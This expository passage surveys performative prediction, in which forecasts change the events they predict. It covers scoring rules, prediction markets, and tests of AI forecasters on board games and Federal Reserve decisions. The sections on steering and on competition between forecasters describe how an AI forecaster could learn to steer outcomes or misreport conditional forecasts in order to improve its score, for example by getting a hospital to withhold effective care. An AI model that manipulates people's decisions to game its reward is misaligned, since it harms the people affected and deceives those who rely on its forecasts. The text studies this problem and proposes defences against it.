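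Other scoring rules can keep the best forecast as close as desired to an honest one, but only if the event has two outcomes and the forecaster's influence has a known limit. Such rules are impractical because they must penalize some errors vastly more than others. Oesterheld and colleagues describe a human expert who could earn millions of dollars for accuracy near 67% but only a few cents for accuracy near 50%. They also prove that, for three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can guarantee forecasts arbitrarily close to honest ones.

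Honesty may also leave several forecasts to choose from. In another of their examples, a newspaper's AI predicts whether depositors will run on a bank, and readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. The probability of a run is

*p* − 1.5(*p* − 0.1)(*p* − 0.6)(*p* − 0.9)

Forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% are all fixed points, so the newspaper could make a run unlikely or very likely with an honest forecast. The 10% and 90% forecasts have the same expected Brier score, 0.09. If the newspaper instead chose the forecast with the best expected score on this curve, it would announce that a run was certain. A run would then happen 94.6% of the time, for an expected score of 0.054.

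Oesterheld and colleagues suggest rewarding forecasters differently. The forecaster would treat the current probability as given, choose the best forecast for it, observe the new probability and repeat. This procedure doesn't reward the forecaster for changing the outcome. If the forecasts settle, they settle at a fixed point, but which one depends on the first forecast. In the bank example, a first forecast of 50% drifts down to 10%, while a first forecast of 70% drifts up to 90%.

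### How a model could come to steer

An AI forecaster trained only on past events gets no reward for steering outcomes, because its forecasts can't change what has already happened. Developers usually train models by gradient descent, which adjusts a model in small steps to reduce its errors. These adjustments don't account for a forecast's effect on the event unless developers deliberately include that effect.

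Hudson (2025), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, lists four ways in which a model could come to steer even if nobody intended it:

- The model may compare possible forecasts and choose the one with the highest expected score, taking into account how people will react.
- Developers or customers may keep the best-scoring models and drop the rest. Models that happened to announce 0% or 100% for the cinema appeal would average 0.20 and survive, while honest ones would average 0.25.
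- A model trained on historical data may learn to seek good scores, and go on doing so after its release, when its forecasts can affect events.
- Developers may build powerful models by some method other than gradient-based training.

These are possibilities, not observed cases. Selection of high-scoring models is perhaps the easiest to imagine, because it requires no planning by the models. It would matter only if many test questions were about events that the forecasts could influence.

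A forecast's influence on the outcome could have serious consequences even if it came from a simple rule. Hudson uses the example of an intensive care unit that gives extra care to patients with a predicted risk of death above 70%. One type of patient has a 90% risk without the extra care and a 20% risk with it. If the model predicts 90%, these patients get the care and 20% die. If developers retrain the model on that result, it predicts 20%, the patients lose the care and 90% die. No forecast for these patients can be accurate once the unit acts on it, because a forecast above 70% lowers their risk to 20% and any other forecast leaves it at 90%.

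A forecast of exactly 70% has the best expected Brier score, 0.13. It is just low enough that patients don't get the extra care, and it is fairly close to the 90% who then die. A forecast slightly above 70% would save most of the patients, but its expected score would be worse, at 0.41.

### Competition between forecasters

The hospital could ask for conditional forecasts, one for each treatment it might choose, but this creates another reason to lie. An honest forecaster would predict 90% mortality without extra care and 20% with it. The hospital would provide the care, and the forecaster's expected Brier score would be 0.16. By claiming that 95% would die even with the care, the forecaster could persuade the hospital to withhold it. The forecaster would then get a better expected score of 0.09, because only the honest 90% forecast would be tested.

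According to Hudson, Othman and Sandholm proved in 2010 that no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can always prevent this if there is a single forecaster and the decision-maker simply picks the most attractive option. Hudson's solution is to have at least two forecasters and to score each one against the others:

forecaster's score = own accuracy − average accuracy of the other forecasters

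If two forecasters both make the false claim about extra care, the hospital withholds it and each gets a penalty of 0.09. The difference is zero, so neither has gained by making the outcome easier to predict. In Hudson's main version, the decision-maker uses the most favourable forecast for each action, so if one forecaster tells the truth, the hospital provides the care and 20% of patients die. The honest forecaster's penalty is then 0.16 and the other's is 0.72. A forecaster who exaggerated a treatment's benefits would also lose, because the hospital would try the treatment and see that the forecast was wrong.

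Under zero-sum scoring, one forecaster's gain is always another's loss. Hudson proves that the decision-maker then chooses its preferred action in every equilibrium, that is, whenever no forecaster can gain by changing only its own forecasts. Among scoring rules that treat all outcomes alike, only zero-sum rules achieve this, so developers would have to introduce zero-sum scoring on purpose.

The proof assumes that every forecaster knows the true probabilities. Real forecasters have different information and make mistakes, sometimes the same ones. The decision-maker also has to stick to the announced rule when forecasters disagree, and the list of actions has to be detailed enough. In Hudson's example, a diner asks for forecasts about restaurants but not about dishes, so a forecaster could still influence which dish the diner orders.

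Hudson tested the idea with small simulated problems, each with eight possible actions and eight possible outcomes. To make steering likely, the training rewarded models for influencing the decision-maker. Models trained without competition became the most accurate about whichever action the decision-maker took, because they steered the decision-maker towards predictable actions. They became less accurate across all the actions, and the decision-maker's results stopped improving early. With zero-sum scoring, accuracy and the decision-maker's results kept improving.

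In another experiment, Hudson began with models that had already learned to steer. Zero-sum competition between two slightly different forecasts from the same model reduced the steering faster and by more than removing the reward for it did. The forecasters did not know the true probabilities in these experiments, which suggests that the method can work without perfect knowledge of them. Hudson has not tested it on real decisions.

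### Calibrated forecasts with poor results

The intensive care unit could also aim for calibration, so that about 70% of patients with a 70% forecast die. In *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, Perdomo (2025) proves that calibrated forecasts always exist for events that forecasts influence, even when every single forecast turns out wrong, and that a computer can find them efficiently, however abruptly people respond.

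Perdomo's method learns from a series of forecasts and results. For each new case, it weights the errors of earlier forecasts by how similar their cases and probabilities are. It moves the forecast up from values where earlier forecasts were too low, and down from values where they were too high, until the weighted errors cancel out. After the last round, it keeps the forecasting rules from all the rounds and picks one at random for each new case. The error shrinks with the square root of the number of observations, so halving it takes about four times as many.

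In the hospital example, forecasts at or just below 70% turn out too low, because 90% of the patients die. Those just above 70% turn out too high, because 20% die. Forecasts on both sides of the threshold can balance these errors. If five patients in seven get a forecast just below it and two in seven get one just above it, overall mortality is

5/7 × 90% + 2/7 × 20% = 70%

The forecasts are now calibrated, as long as an auditor groups nearly equal forecasts together. Of every 700 patients, 490 die, but only 140 would have died if all 700 had received the extra care. Calibration requires only that forecasts match results, and here they match because the hospital withholds effective care from most patients.

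Perdomo's guarantee covers only tests that treat almost identical forecasts almost identically, so an auditor who separated forecasts of 69.9% from forecasts of 70.1% would immediately see the problem. The guarantee also assumes that forecasts affect outcomes but not the characteristics the model uses to make them, so it wouldn't cover cases where people change their behaviour to get a better rating.

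In Perdomo's own example, an event's probability is one percentage point above the forecast when the forecast is 50% or lower, and one point below it when the forecast is higher. Calibrated forecasts stay near 50% and score about 0.25, no better than guessing. A forecast of 0% or 100% makes the true probability 1% or 99% and scores 0.01. Perdomo concludes that a good forecaster has to steer outcomes as well as match them. That may be reasonable if the aim includes the outcome people want, but if accuracy is the only aim, the hospital's best forecast was still the one that caused the most deaths.

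The finished forecasting rule also relies on people continuing to respond in the same way, so it can fail if a controlling actor changes course. The round-by-round method, however, stays calibrated even against an opponent who sees each forecast before choosing the outcome. Suppose Moriarty prevents the event whenever Holmes gives it a probability above 50% and causes it otherwise. Holmes can keep his forecasts close to 50%, and the event will happen about half the time. His forecasts will be well calibrated but won't help him predict what Moriarty will do next.

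### Market prices as self-fulfilling forecasts

The price of a prediction-market contract is a public forecast that many people can see at once. Nechepurenko (2026), in *Price as Focal Point*, argues that this visibility can make the price a focal point, something people coordinate around because they expect others to do the same. For example, donors who privately doubt a candidate may each keep giving until a falling price shows them that others have doubts too.

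Nechepurenko describes a self-fulfilling loop. When the market price of an outcome rises, people take the rise as evidence that informed observers think the outcome has become more likely, and they change their behaviour in ways that make it more likely. The loop is strongest when the price is easy to understand, the price change lasts, and people consider the market credible and are trying to coordinate under uncertainty. Competing signals, such as polls that disagree with the price, weaken it. Donors, journalists and party officials probably matter more than ordinary voters, because they watch these prices more closely.

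Joe Biden's withdrawal from the 2024 presidential election is the main political example. Polymarket's odds that he would withdraw rose from about 19% before his June debate with Donald Trump to about 50% the next day. Donors and officials who saw this may have become more willing to abandon him. But they had also watched the debate, and they would probably have reconsidered their support even without the market.

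To judge which price movements people are likely to act on, Nechepurenko proposes an index:

credibility = persistence × (1 − two-sidedness) × (1 − concentration)

Two-sidedness is high when buying and selling are balanced, and concentration is high when a few traders hold most of the contracts. Trump's contract rose by 11 cents after the debate, but four hours later it was only 2 cents above its earlier price. A similar rise after the July attempt to assassinate him lasted all four hours. Nechepurenko gives the debate a score of about 0.15 and the assassination attempt about 0.68.

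These scores are rough estimates. Nechepurenko had no direct figures for concentration and judged two-sidedness from other researchers' descriptions. The index gives a higher score to one-sided trading, which may reflect agreement but could equally come from a manipulator. The reversal after the debate was in the contract on Trump's victory, so it doesn't show that the odds of Biden's withdrawal were short-lived.

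Nechepurenko considers the evidence strongest in finance. After unexpectedly high American inflation figures in April 2024, the market-implied probability of an interest-rate cut in June fell from about 50% to 19.4% in a day, and traders and companies adjusted their plans. This shows people using a public probability, but not that the probability changed the Federal Reserve's decision, since the inflation figures were themselves a reason for the Fed to wait.

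A high price can also reduce the favourite's chances, if its supporters relax or the other side campaigns harder. Betting markets gave Remain about a 75% chance on the day of the 2016 Brexit referendum, and Remain lost. But that could have happened without any such effect, since an event with a 25% chance happens one time in four. Nechepurenko acknowledges that nobody can tell from such cases whether the forecast influenced the result or was simply wrong, and that the size of any self-fulfilling effect is still unknown.

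Researchers could study the effects of a forecast by changing market prices at random. *How manipulable are prediction markets?* (2025) reports an experiment that did this by making trades in 817 markets. The effects on prices faded somewhat but were still visible 60 days later. Prices were harder to move in markets with more traders, more trading or an outside source of probabilities. These results are less reassuring than the older evidence that manipulated prices recover quickly. But the experiment measured effects on prices, not whether donors, voters or officials behaved differently as a result.

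### Steering with a trusted forecast

Suppose the cinema's owner secretly controls the newspaper's forecast. Announcing 100% instead of 50% raises the appeal's chance of success from 50% to 80%. It also improves the newspaper's expected Brier score from 0.25 to 0.20, so readers who rank forecasters by their scores would trust it more. A calibration check over many appeals would reveal the exaggeration, because only 80% of the appeals forecast as certain to succeed would do so.

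Calibration does not protect against steering when there are several fixed points. Someone who wants the bank in the earlier example to fail can have the newspaper announce a 90% chance of a run, and the announcement makes the chance 90%. The forecast is accurate, so it doesn't hurt the newspaper's track record. To detect the steering, an outsider would need to know who wanted the run and that a forecast of 10% would also have been accurate.

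Góis, Mofakhami and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Prediction on Games and Mechanism Design*, study this problem in groups that need a minimum number of people to cooperate. For example, suppose a flood threatens ten households, and six must fill sandbags to save the street. Each household prefers to leave the work to others and helps only if it expects exactly five others to help. If a trusted forecaster names six households that will help, those six help, the street is safe, and the forecast is perfectly accurate. A forecast that nobody will help is also perfectly accurate, because each household then expects no others to help and can't save the street alone, so it doesn't help either.

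A forecaster who cares only about accuracy has no reason to prefer the forecast that saves the street, and retraining usually leads to the forecast that nobody will help. If the first forecast names eight households, everyone decides that the others will manage and nobody helps. The next forecast then names nobody, and so does every forecast after that. In this example, retraining leads to the street being saved only if the first forecast names exactly six households. If the forecaster began by tossing a coin for each household, the first forecast would name six about 21% of the time. Góis and colleagues prove that, under similar assumptions, repeatedly maximizing accuracy is likely to produce the worst result for the group.

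Researchers also trained a forecaster to make predictions that increase cooperation. In simulations, the groups did better, but the forecasts became less accurate. The same method would also work for someone who wanted to influence a group for worse reasons.

Trust limits how far such a forecaster can go. In their model, each person compares the forecaster's record with their own expectations. Suppose a resident is 50% confident in the forecaster and thinks a neighbour is 50% likely to help, while the forecaster says 90%. If the neighbour doesn't help, the resident's confidence falls to

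(0.5 × 0.1) ÷ (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 17%

If the neighbour helps, the probability rises to 64%. A forecaster that often exaggerates will soon lose its influence, but it can build trust with accurate forecasts and then exaggerate once, when the stakes are high. A forecaster that chooses between accurate forecasts loses no trust.

An actor may also try to influence someone else's forecast. In August 2026, shortly before the American midterm elections, a 21-year-old man published fake polls. He described them as a social experiment to see how fast invented figures would spread, and denied trying to profit, according to Michigan Public's *What a fake poll reveals about worries around prediction markets* (2026). Fake polls could also move a market price, which journalists might then report as independent evidence. That month, the Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *A Handful of Bettors Are Setting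 the Odds on the 2026 Midterms* reported that ten accounts did 17% of all trading in Polymarket's contracts on the congressional elections. That share doesn't prove that these accounts set the prices. But most state-level markets had little trading, so a single determined buyer could probably have moved prices in many of them.

Public suspicion makes steering harder, but it also makes honest forecasts less useful. Choo, Kaplan and Zultan (2021) ran experiments in which managers could base decisions on market prices that other participants might have manipulated. The managers underused the information in the prices, and suspecting manipulation led them to choose worse policies even when there was none.

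## How well AI forecasters predict the choices of other actors

When a board, committee or official controls an outcome, forecasting it means predicting that actor's decision. AI forecasters now roughly match professional human forecasters on broad sets of questions, but experiments focused on other people's decisions have produced much weaker results.

### From question to probability

Suppose someone asks an AI forecaster whether the lithium company will announce a higher output target by 31 December. The system reads the exact terms of the question, including the deadline and the source that will settle it, and then searches the news. In the system that Alur and colleagues built, several copies of a language model research the question independently. Each copy chooses its next search based on what it has already found, so one that reads about falling lithium prices might then look up the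 company's debts.

Each copy then looks for base rates, weighs the evidence and states a probability. Metaculus, a forecasting platform that runs tournaments for AI forecasters ("bots"), has published the instructions it gives its own bots. The bots must write down how much time is left, what will happen if nothing changes, and one scenario for each answer. Metaculus also reminds them that "good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo outcome".

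Separate runs of an AI forecaster on the same question can give different answers, because one may miss an important article or use the wrong base rate. Developers therefore combine several runs. Alur and colleagues found a simple average hard to beat. A language model that read all the forecasts and chose a final number gave too much weight to outliers and did worse than the average. Their system instead uses a supervising model to find where the runs disagree and search for facts to settle those disagreements.

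The last step is a statistical adjustment. Alur and colleagues observe that language models hedge towards 50%, and may say 60% when 85% would be right. A common correction, called Platt scaling, turns the stated probability *p* into a new one, *p*′:

ln(*p*′ ÷ (1 − *p*′)) = *a* × ln(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)) + *b*

Developers estimate *a* and *b* from past questions. If *a* is 2 and *b* is 0, the formula squares the odds. A forecast of 80% has odds of 4 to 1, which become 16 to 1, or 94%. This improves the score if the model was too cautious. But if the 80% was the chance that the mining board raises its target again, the correction also cuts the stated chance of a turning point from 20% to 6%.

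Some newer systems convert evidence into a probability differently. In *LEAP* (2026), the language model assesses only what each piece of evidence implies, and an explicit formula combines those assessments into a probability, so users can see how much each piece contributed.

None of these steps requires the system to work out who can decide the outcome. It considers the mining board only if a search happens to turn it up or the model includes it in a scenario. GreeneiBot2, which won Metaculus's bot tournament in spring 2026, runs several kinds of news and web search in parallel and takes screenshots of the pages used to resolve each question. Its developer doesn't mention a separate step for identifying who can decide the outcome in the bot's public description.

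It isn't known whether such a step would help. Metaculus surveyed the developers after that tournament and compared 33 features of their bots with the bots' scores, but none of the features concerned who controls the outcome. Explicit use of base rates had almost no correlation with the score (0.02). The correlation was 0.34 for checking similar questions or markets and −0.30 for pushing forecasts away from 50%. None of these correlations was statistically significant after a correction for the number of features tested.

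### Tournament results in 2026

Metaculus compares a team of the ten best bots with a team of ten professional forecasters. For a yes-or-no question, the bots' score is

100 × ln(bots' probability for what happened ÷ professionals' probability for what happened)

A score of zero means that the bots and the professionals did equally well. In the second quarter of 2025 the bots averaged −20.03, roughly what they would get by giving 49% to outcomes that the professionals gave 60%. In spring 2026 they averaged −1.25 over 99 questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the gap had shrunk to 0.26 points by summer, far too small to distinguish from chance. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot, down from nine in the spring. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, so adding weaker bots made the average worse.

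Results on a second benchmark are similar. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* found little or no remaining gap between AI systems and "superforecasters", people with an exceptional record of accuracy.

These averages combine questions about outcomes that different people control. One question in the spring tournament asked whether OpenAI would file to go public before 15 March, which was up to the company. Another asked how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter, which also depended on its customers. Metaculus breaks down the scores by question format (the bots did better on numerical questions and worse on the rest) but not by who controls the outcome.

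The bots could therefore have tied overall despite a large weakness in predicting the choices of other actors. If a single actor controlled the outcome in 20 of the 99 spring questions and the bots averaged −20 on those, an average of +3.5 on the other 79 would still have produced the overall score of −1.25. It is just as possible that the bots did better on the questions a single actor controlled and worse on the rest.

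An older study, *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, tested four models from 2025 and earlier on 150 questions, 25 in each of six subjects, without web access. GPT-5 answered 84% correctly in geopolitics but 52% in sport. With 25 questions per subject, a single answer changes the result by four percentage points. Giving the models news articles raised accuracy in some subjects and lowered it in others. GPT-5 improved from 64% to 72% in politics, while Claude 3.7 fell from 68% to 52% in technology.

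One error in that study was on a question about a decision the American government controlled, whether its tariffs on China would exceed 150% by the end of June 2025. Without news, a model predicted no with 85% confidence, citing precedent and the difficulty of changing policy. After being given headlines from April and May that described an increase to 150% as likely, it switched to yes with 65% confidence. The increase didn't happen. The headlines were about what the government might do, but the question was whether it would act by a deadline. Current models may handle such cases better, but the tournament scores don't show whether they do.

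### Predicting a board game with and without the other players' orders

*From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds* (Ni, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measures how much accuracy a model loses without information about what other people are about to do. It uses records of Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players move armies and fleets around a map of Europe. The players write their orders in secret, and all the orders then take effect at once. Fixed rules determine the next board from the current board and everyone's orders, so the players' choices are the only source of uncertainty about the next board.

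The researchers gave language models the current board in the game Diplomacy and had them predict the next one. One version of the task also gave the model every player's orders, while the other gave it only one player's orders, so it had to anticipate the rest. In a parallel test on the prediction market Polymarket, the model had to predict whether a contract's price would fall, stay the same or rise over the next hour. The best model on Diplomacy was Qwen3-8B, a fairly small open model, after the researchers trained it on 20,000 examples from each setting.

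| Qwen3-8B, share of correct predictions | Everyone's actions known | One actor's actions known |
|---|---|---|
| Diplomacy: whole next board | 65.1% | 20.8% |
| – when units move and fight | 30.8% | 1.8% |
| – when units only retreat, appear or disband | 100% | 40.0% |
| Polymarket: direction of the price | 65.5% | 60.2% |
| – hours with two or more orders from others | 60.5% | 55.9% |
| – quieter hours | 69.5% | 63.7% |

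Ni and colleagues explain the difference with a standard rule of probability. Given the history and one player's orders,

P(next board) = Σ P(others' orders) × P(next board, given all orders)

where the sum runs over every combination of orders that the other players might give. A model that sees all the orders needs to know only how the game works. A model that sees one player's orders also has to predict six other people, and errors about them multiply. If it guessed each opponent's orders correctly 80% of the time, independently, it would get all six right only 0.8⁶ = 26% of the time.

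One misplaced army makes the whole predicted board wrong, so Ni and colleagues also scored each unit separately, from 0 to 100. The trained Qwen3-8B scored 97.7 when given every player's orders and 84.3 when given only one player's. The second score was only slightly better than the 81.5 for predicting that nothing on the board would change. In the phases when units move and fight, no model predicted more whole boards correctly than a crude rule that carried out the one player's orders and left all other units in place.

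The drop from 65.1% to 20.8% measures how much the next board depends on the other players' choices. A better forecaster could close only part of this gap, because even an ideal one couldn't see secret orders, and good players have reasons to be unpredictable. We don't know how large that part is.

### Why the loss was smaller on Polymarket

On Polymarket, giving the model the other traders' orders added only about five percentage points. One reason is that most of the examples began when a trader placed an unusually large order, equal to at least a tenth of the previous day's trading. The model's input already included that order, which often moved the price by itself. When the trader whose actions were in the input did nothing, the other traders' orders helped considerably more.

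Another reason is that a complete list of orders doesn't determine the price. The same purchase can move the price a lot or a little, depending on the offers already waiting in the market, which the records don't show. This limited accuracy to 65.5% even when the model knew every order, so accuracy had less room to fall without them. The two tasks also differ in difficulty, since one requires choosing among three directions and the other requires predicting the position of every piece on a map. The figures therefore don't show that traders are easier to predict than Diplomacy players.

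Using a larger model barely helped when the other players' orders were missing. Qwen3-8B has nearly five times as many parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) as Qwen3-1.7B. On Diplomacy, it was 5.4 percentage points better when both models were given all the orders, but only 0.7 points better when they were given one player's. GPT-6-Sol, a commercial model that Ni and colleagues used without extra training, predicted 40.5% of boards correctly with all the orders and 7.5% with one player's.

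Longer histories didn't solve the problem either. Adding the boards and orders from earlier phases helped Qwen3-1.7B slightly and GPT-6-Sol somewhat more, but made another commercial model, GPT-6-Luna, worse. This may be because past moves fit many different plans. A player who has spent two turns moving an army to the German border may be about to attack Germany or guarding against a German attack.

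Asking the models explicitly to predict the other actors' behaviour raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy on Diplomacy only from 20.8% to 22.9%. GPT-6-Sol improved more, from 7.5% to 11.9% on Diplomacy and from 48.5% to 52.6% on Polymarket. This is some of the most direct evidence that an AI forecaster can benefit from thinking about the actors first, although the predictions remained poor.

### Planning against imagined opponents

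Errors in predicting other people's choices accumulate when a model forecasts several steps ahead. Ni and colleagues had Qwen3-8B predict five phases of Diplomacy in a row, using each predicted board as the starting point for the next. By the fifth phase, its score for individual units was 94.1 when it was given every player's orders for each phase, but 55.4 when it was given only one player's.

The models also misjudged the effect of changing a single decision. The researchers replaced one player's orders with alternatives and checked the result with the game's rules. When the new orders led to exactly the same board, Qwen3-8B still predicted a difference 59.6% of the time if it wasn't given the other players' orders, and 29.4% of the time if it was. It had apparently predicted different moves by the opponents for each set of orders and attributed the difference to the player's own choice.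 An adviser who asks an AI forecaster what will happen under each of two policies could run into the same problem.

In one experiment, a computer player chose among up to ten possible moves by using a model to predict which would turn out best. When the model wasn't given the opponents' orders, the predicted benefit grew with the number of options, but the player's real results hardly improved. With more options, the player was more likely to find one that the model overrated.

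These planning experiments used computer opponents that always respond to the same position in the same way. The prediction tests used games between people who couldn't send each other messages, whereas real companies and governments talk a great deal about their plans. A steered trend may also be easier to predict than a Diplomacy game, because the forecaster has to predict one controlling actor rather than six rivals at once.

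### Simulating the Federal Reserve

The Federal Open Market Committee, which sets American interest rates, is a good test of whether AI can predict the choices of an actor known to control the outcome. It meets eight times a year to raise, hold or cut rates, and its members have left a long record of speeches. The persistence forecast, which predicts that the committee will repeat its last decision, does well because the committee often does so.

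Helm and Dassori (2026), in *A Persona-based Rate Action Index*, built simulated versions, or "personas", of 17 of the 19 officials who take part in rate-setting meetings. Each persona combined a small language model, GPT-4o mini, with a biography and a searchable collection of the official's own statements. They gave the personas the latest inflation, unemployment and interest rates and asked them 30 questions about monetary policy. They then scored how far each answer favoured higher rates ("hawkish") or lower rates ("dovish") and averaged the scores into an index. Finally, they used earlier meetings to learn which values of the index went with a raise, a hold or a cut.

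From 2022 to 2025 the index predicted 69% of 32 decisions correctly. The persistence forecast got 78%. The decision differed from the previous one at seven meetings, where persistence fails by definition. The personas got 29% of those right. These percentages translate into the following counts:

| | Persistence | Persona index |
|---|---|---|
| Same decision as last time (25 meetings) | 25 correct | 20 correct |
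| New decision (7 meetings) | 0 correct | 2 correct |
| All 32 meetings | 25 (78%) | 22 (69%) |

The personas made two more correct calls at turning points but five fewer at meetings where nothing changed. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much worse it is to miss a turning point than to raise a false alarm.

The index never predicted a cut, although the committee made six. Helm and Dassori attribute this to the index's single scale from dovish to hawkish. An official who wants to hold a high rate steady and one who wants to trim it slightly can sound much the same, because both think inflation still needs restraining and differ only on whether to start easing now.

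The personas did capture the officials' general outlook. Their order from dovish to hawkish agreed fairly well with the officials' reputations in the press (rank correlation 0.63). The index was also more closely related to interest rates eight meetings later (0.84) than to rates at the time (0.42). Officials' language may therefore be a better guide to where rates are heading than to when the committee will act. But the data cover only about one full cycle of falling and rising rates, and such smooth series can correlate by coincidence.

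Asking the personas directly how they would vote produced only 53% correct predictions, worse than measuring the tone of their answers. An index based on the chair's persona alone was right 69% of the time, the same as one based on the full committee. This might mean that forecasters should focus on the chair, or only that members of a committee that usually agrees sound alike.

### Whether the models already knew the answers

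*LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* distinguishes two ways a test on past events can leak the answer. The inputs may include information that nobody had at the time, or the model may have learned the outcome during training.

To keep later information out of the inputs, Helm and Dassori withheld each of the committee's meeting transcripts until its release date, about five years after the meeting. When they skipped this step, accuracy rose from 69% to 75%. But they couldn't remove what GPT-4o mini had learned from its training data, which run to late 2023. On meetings after that date, the index did no better than always predicting a hold.

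*FedSight AI* (Hou, Rao and colleagues, 2025) describes a rival system that scored far higher. Three simulated committee members read economic data and regional reports, debated three policy options and voted. The best version correctly predicted 15 of the 16 decisions in 2023 and 2024 (93.75%). In the one it missed, it got the direction right but the size of the change wrong by a quarter of a percentage point.

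Persistence would have predicted the right direction at 12 of those 16 meetings. It would have missed June, July and September 2023, when the committee paused, raised once more and paused again, and September 2024, when it began to cut. FedSight's simulated members ran on GPT-4o, whose training data extend to October 2023. Three of the four turning points and all four rate rises in the test therefore happened before the training data ended.

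That leaves September 2024 as the only turning point the model couldn't have learned about. But Hou and colleagues also gave the system the probabilities implied by interest-rate futures, contracts whose prices reflect what traders expect the committee to do. By then, traders were certain of a cut and disagreed only about its size. FedSight may have predicted that decision mostly by relying on the market's forecast.

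Hou and colleagues reply that simulated members who deliberate over current data do better than models that rely on what they learned in training. This doesn't rule out memory, because a model can use current data and memory together. Their system also correctly predicted the outcome of every meeting in 2018, but those meetings took place long before the end of its training data.

However, a model may have seen the answers in training and still score poorly. Takano, Hirano and Nakagawa (2025), in *Modeling Hawkish-Dovish Latent Beliefs in Multi-Agent Debate-Based LLMs*, ran a similar debate with GPT-4o mini on 60 meetings between 2000 and 2025, most of them before the model's training data end. They filtered out easy cases in which the committee was repeating itself, and kept 15 raises, 30 holds and 15 cuts. The model correctly predicted 7 raises, 20 holds and 4 cuts, or 31 of the 60 decisions,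 one more than it would have got by always predicting a hold.

Takano and colleagues' model never predicted a cut when the committee raised rates, or the reverse. As with the personas, the direction was easier to predict than the timing. The model was given regional reports and economic data but no market probabilities, which may explain much of the difference between its results and FedSight's. A system that is no more accurate than always predicting "hold" on a balanced set of difficult meetings has learned little about when the committee changes rates.

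### Role-play as a way to forecast conflicts

Researchers used people to simulate decisions long before they used language models. In *Forecasting Decisions in Conflict Situations* (2002), Kesten Green compared ways of predicting how real disputes had ended. He disguised the disputes so that participants wouldn't recognise them. Some participants read a description and chose the most likely outcome from a list. Others each played one of the parties, and argued and negotiated until they reached a decision, which Green used as the forecast.

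Across six conflicts, the role-players' decisions matched what had happened 64% of the time. Game theorists were right 37% of the time, and people using ordinary judgment 28%. Green's 2005 follow-up covered eight conflicts, including a nurses' pay dispute, a takeover battle and a quarrel between countries over river water. Role-play, which he now called simulated interaction, was right about 62% of the time, and game theorists about 31%.

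Imagining yourself in another person's position isn't enough to predict their decisions well. In 2011, Green and J. Scott Armstrong asked people to think through each party's position in nine conflicts and then predict the decision. Students were right 33% of the time and more experienced participants 31%, compared with 28% for guessing. Groups that acted out the same conflicts were right 60% of the time. This may be because each side's demands change in response to the other's, and one person can't easily reproduce that exchange in their head.

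The comparison has several weaknesses:

- Eight conflicts are a small sample, however many sessions Green ran on each. If role-play happens to suit three of them, the average looks impressive.
- The game theorists worked from short descriptions. They might have done better with time to interview the parties, collect data and build a proper model.
- Role-play used several people for each forecast, while the other methods mostly used one, so some of the benefit may come from having more minds on the problem.
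- Choosing from a short list is easier than forecasting an open-ended dispute, in which the parties may find a solution that nobody listed.

Green also chose disputes between a few identifiable parties who were negotiating with each other. A mining board that sets its own target each December isn't negotiating in that sense, so role-play seems more promising for a strike or a trade dispute than for a decision one actor makes alone.

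The simulated committees apply the same method with language models, but interaction has helped them less. Takano and colleagues found that debate raised the models' score from 0.42 to 0.48 on a combined measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1. Votes to hold also rose, from 234 of 420 before the debate to 296 afterwards, which contradicts their conclusion that debate weakens the models' bias towards predicting a hold. Seven copies of one language model share the same knowledge and tendencies, so they may converge on a cautious answer more readily than seven people with different interests would.

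### Reading an announcement as a forecast or a commitment

Actors who control an outcome often say what they're going to do. In 2012, the economists Jeffrey Campbell, Charles Evans, Jonas Fisher and Alejandro Justiniano distinguished two kinds of statement by central banks about future policy. A Delphic statement, named after the oracle at Delphi, is the bank's forecast of what it will do. An Odyssean statement is a commitment, named after Odysseus, who ordered his crew to tie him to the mast so that he couldn't steer towards the Sirens.

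In August 2011, the Federal Reserve announced that economic conditions would probably justify exceptionally low interest rates "at least through mid-2013". This statement could be read as Delphic, meaning that the Fed expected the economy to stay weak and would raise rates earlier if it recovered, or as Odyssean, meaning that the Fed was promising to keep rates low even if the economy recovered. Both readings imply the same rates in a weak economy, so a forecaster needs to know which is right mainly when events differ from what the actor expected.

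Likewise, the mining company's statement "We expect to produce 161 next year" is Delphic, and a fall in the price of lithium could quickly make it obsolete. A signed contract to deliver 161, with heavy penalties for falling short, is Odyssean. To tell the two apart, a forecaster can check what the actor would lose by backing out, who could release it from the promise, and whether the statement includes conditions under which it no longer applies.

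The conditions an actor sets for its own decisions are easy to misread. In December 2012 the Fed stopped giving a date for how long it expected to keep rates near zero. It said instead that it would keep them there at least as long as unemployment was above 6.5%, provided that expected inflation stayed low. Unemployment fell below 6.5% in spring 2014, but the Fed didn't raise rates until December 2015. It had never promised to raise them once unemployment crossed the threshold, so anyone who treated the threshold as a trigger would have predicted the increase more than a year and a half too early.

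### Concealed and faked intentions

Some actors have to hide a change of policy until they make it. In September 2011 the Swiss National Bank set a minimum exchange rate of 1.20 francs per euro and promised to buy unlimited amounts of foreign currency to defend it. The minimum held for more than three years. On 12 January 2015 the bank's vice-chairman, Jean-Pierre Danthine, publicly called it a cornerstone of the bank's policy. Three days later the bank abolished it, and the franc rose sharply.

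If the bank had hinted that it would drop the floor, traders would have bought francs in advance at the bank's expense. So a central bank about to drop the floor had the same reason to defend it in public as one that meant to keep it, and even firm reassurances were weak evidence that the floor would stay.

Bluffing weakens other announcements in the same way. Suppose a company is equally likely to be planning to increase output or to leave it unchanged, and that companies planning an increase announce one 90% of the time. If companies planning no change falsely announce an increase 10% of the time, an announcement raises the probability of an increase from 50% to 90%. If they do so 60% of the time, perhaps to discourage a rival from building a mine, it raises the probability only to 60%.

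Actions are usually harder to fake than words, but an actor with enough at stake can fake them too. Before the Normandy landings in 1944, the Allies set up a fictitious army in south-east England, with dummy landing craft and fake radio traffic, to persuade Germany that the main invasion would come at Calais. German analysts who distrusted public statements and looked for physical preparations would still have found the evidence the Allies had planted.

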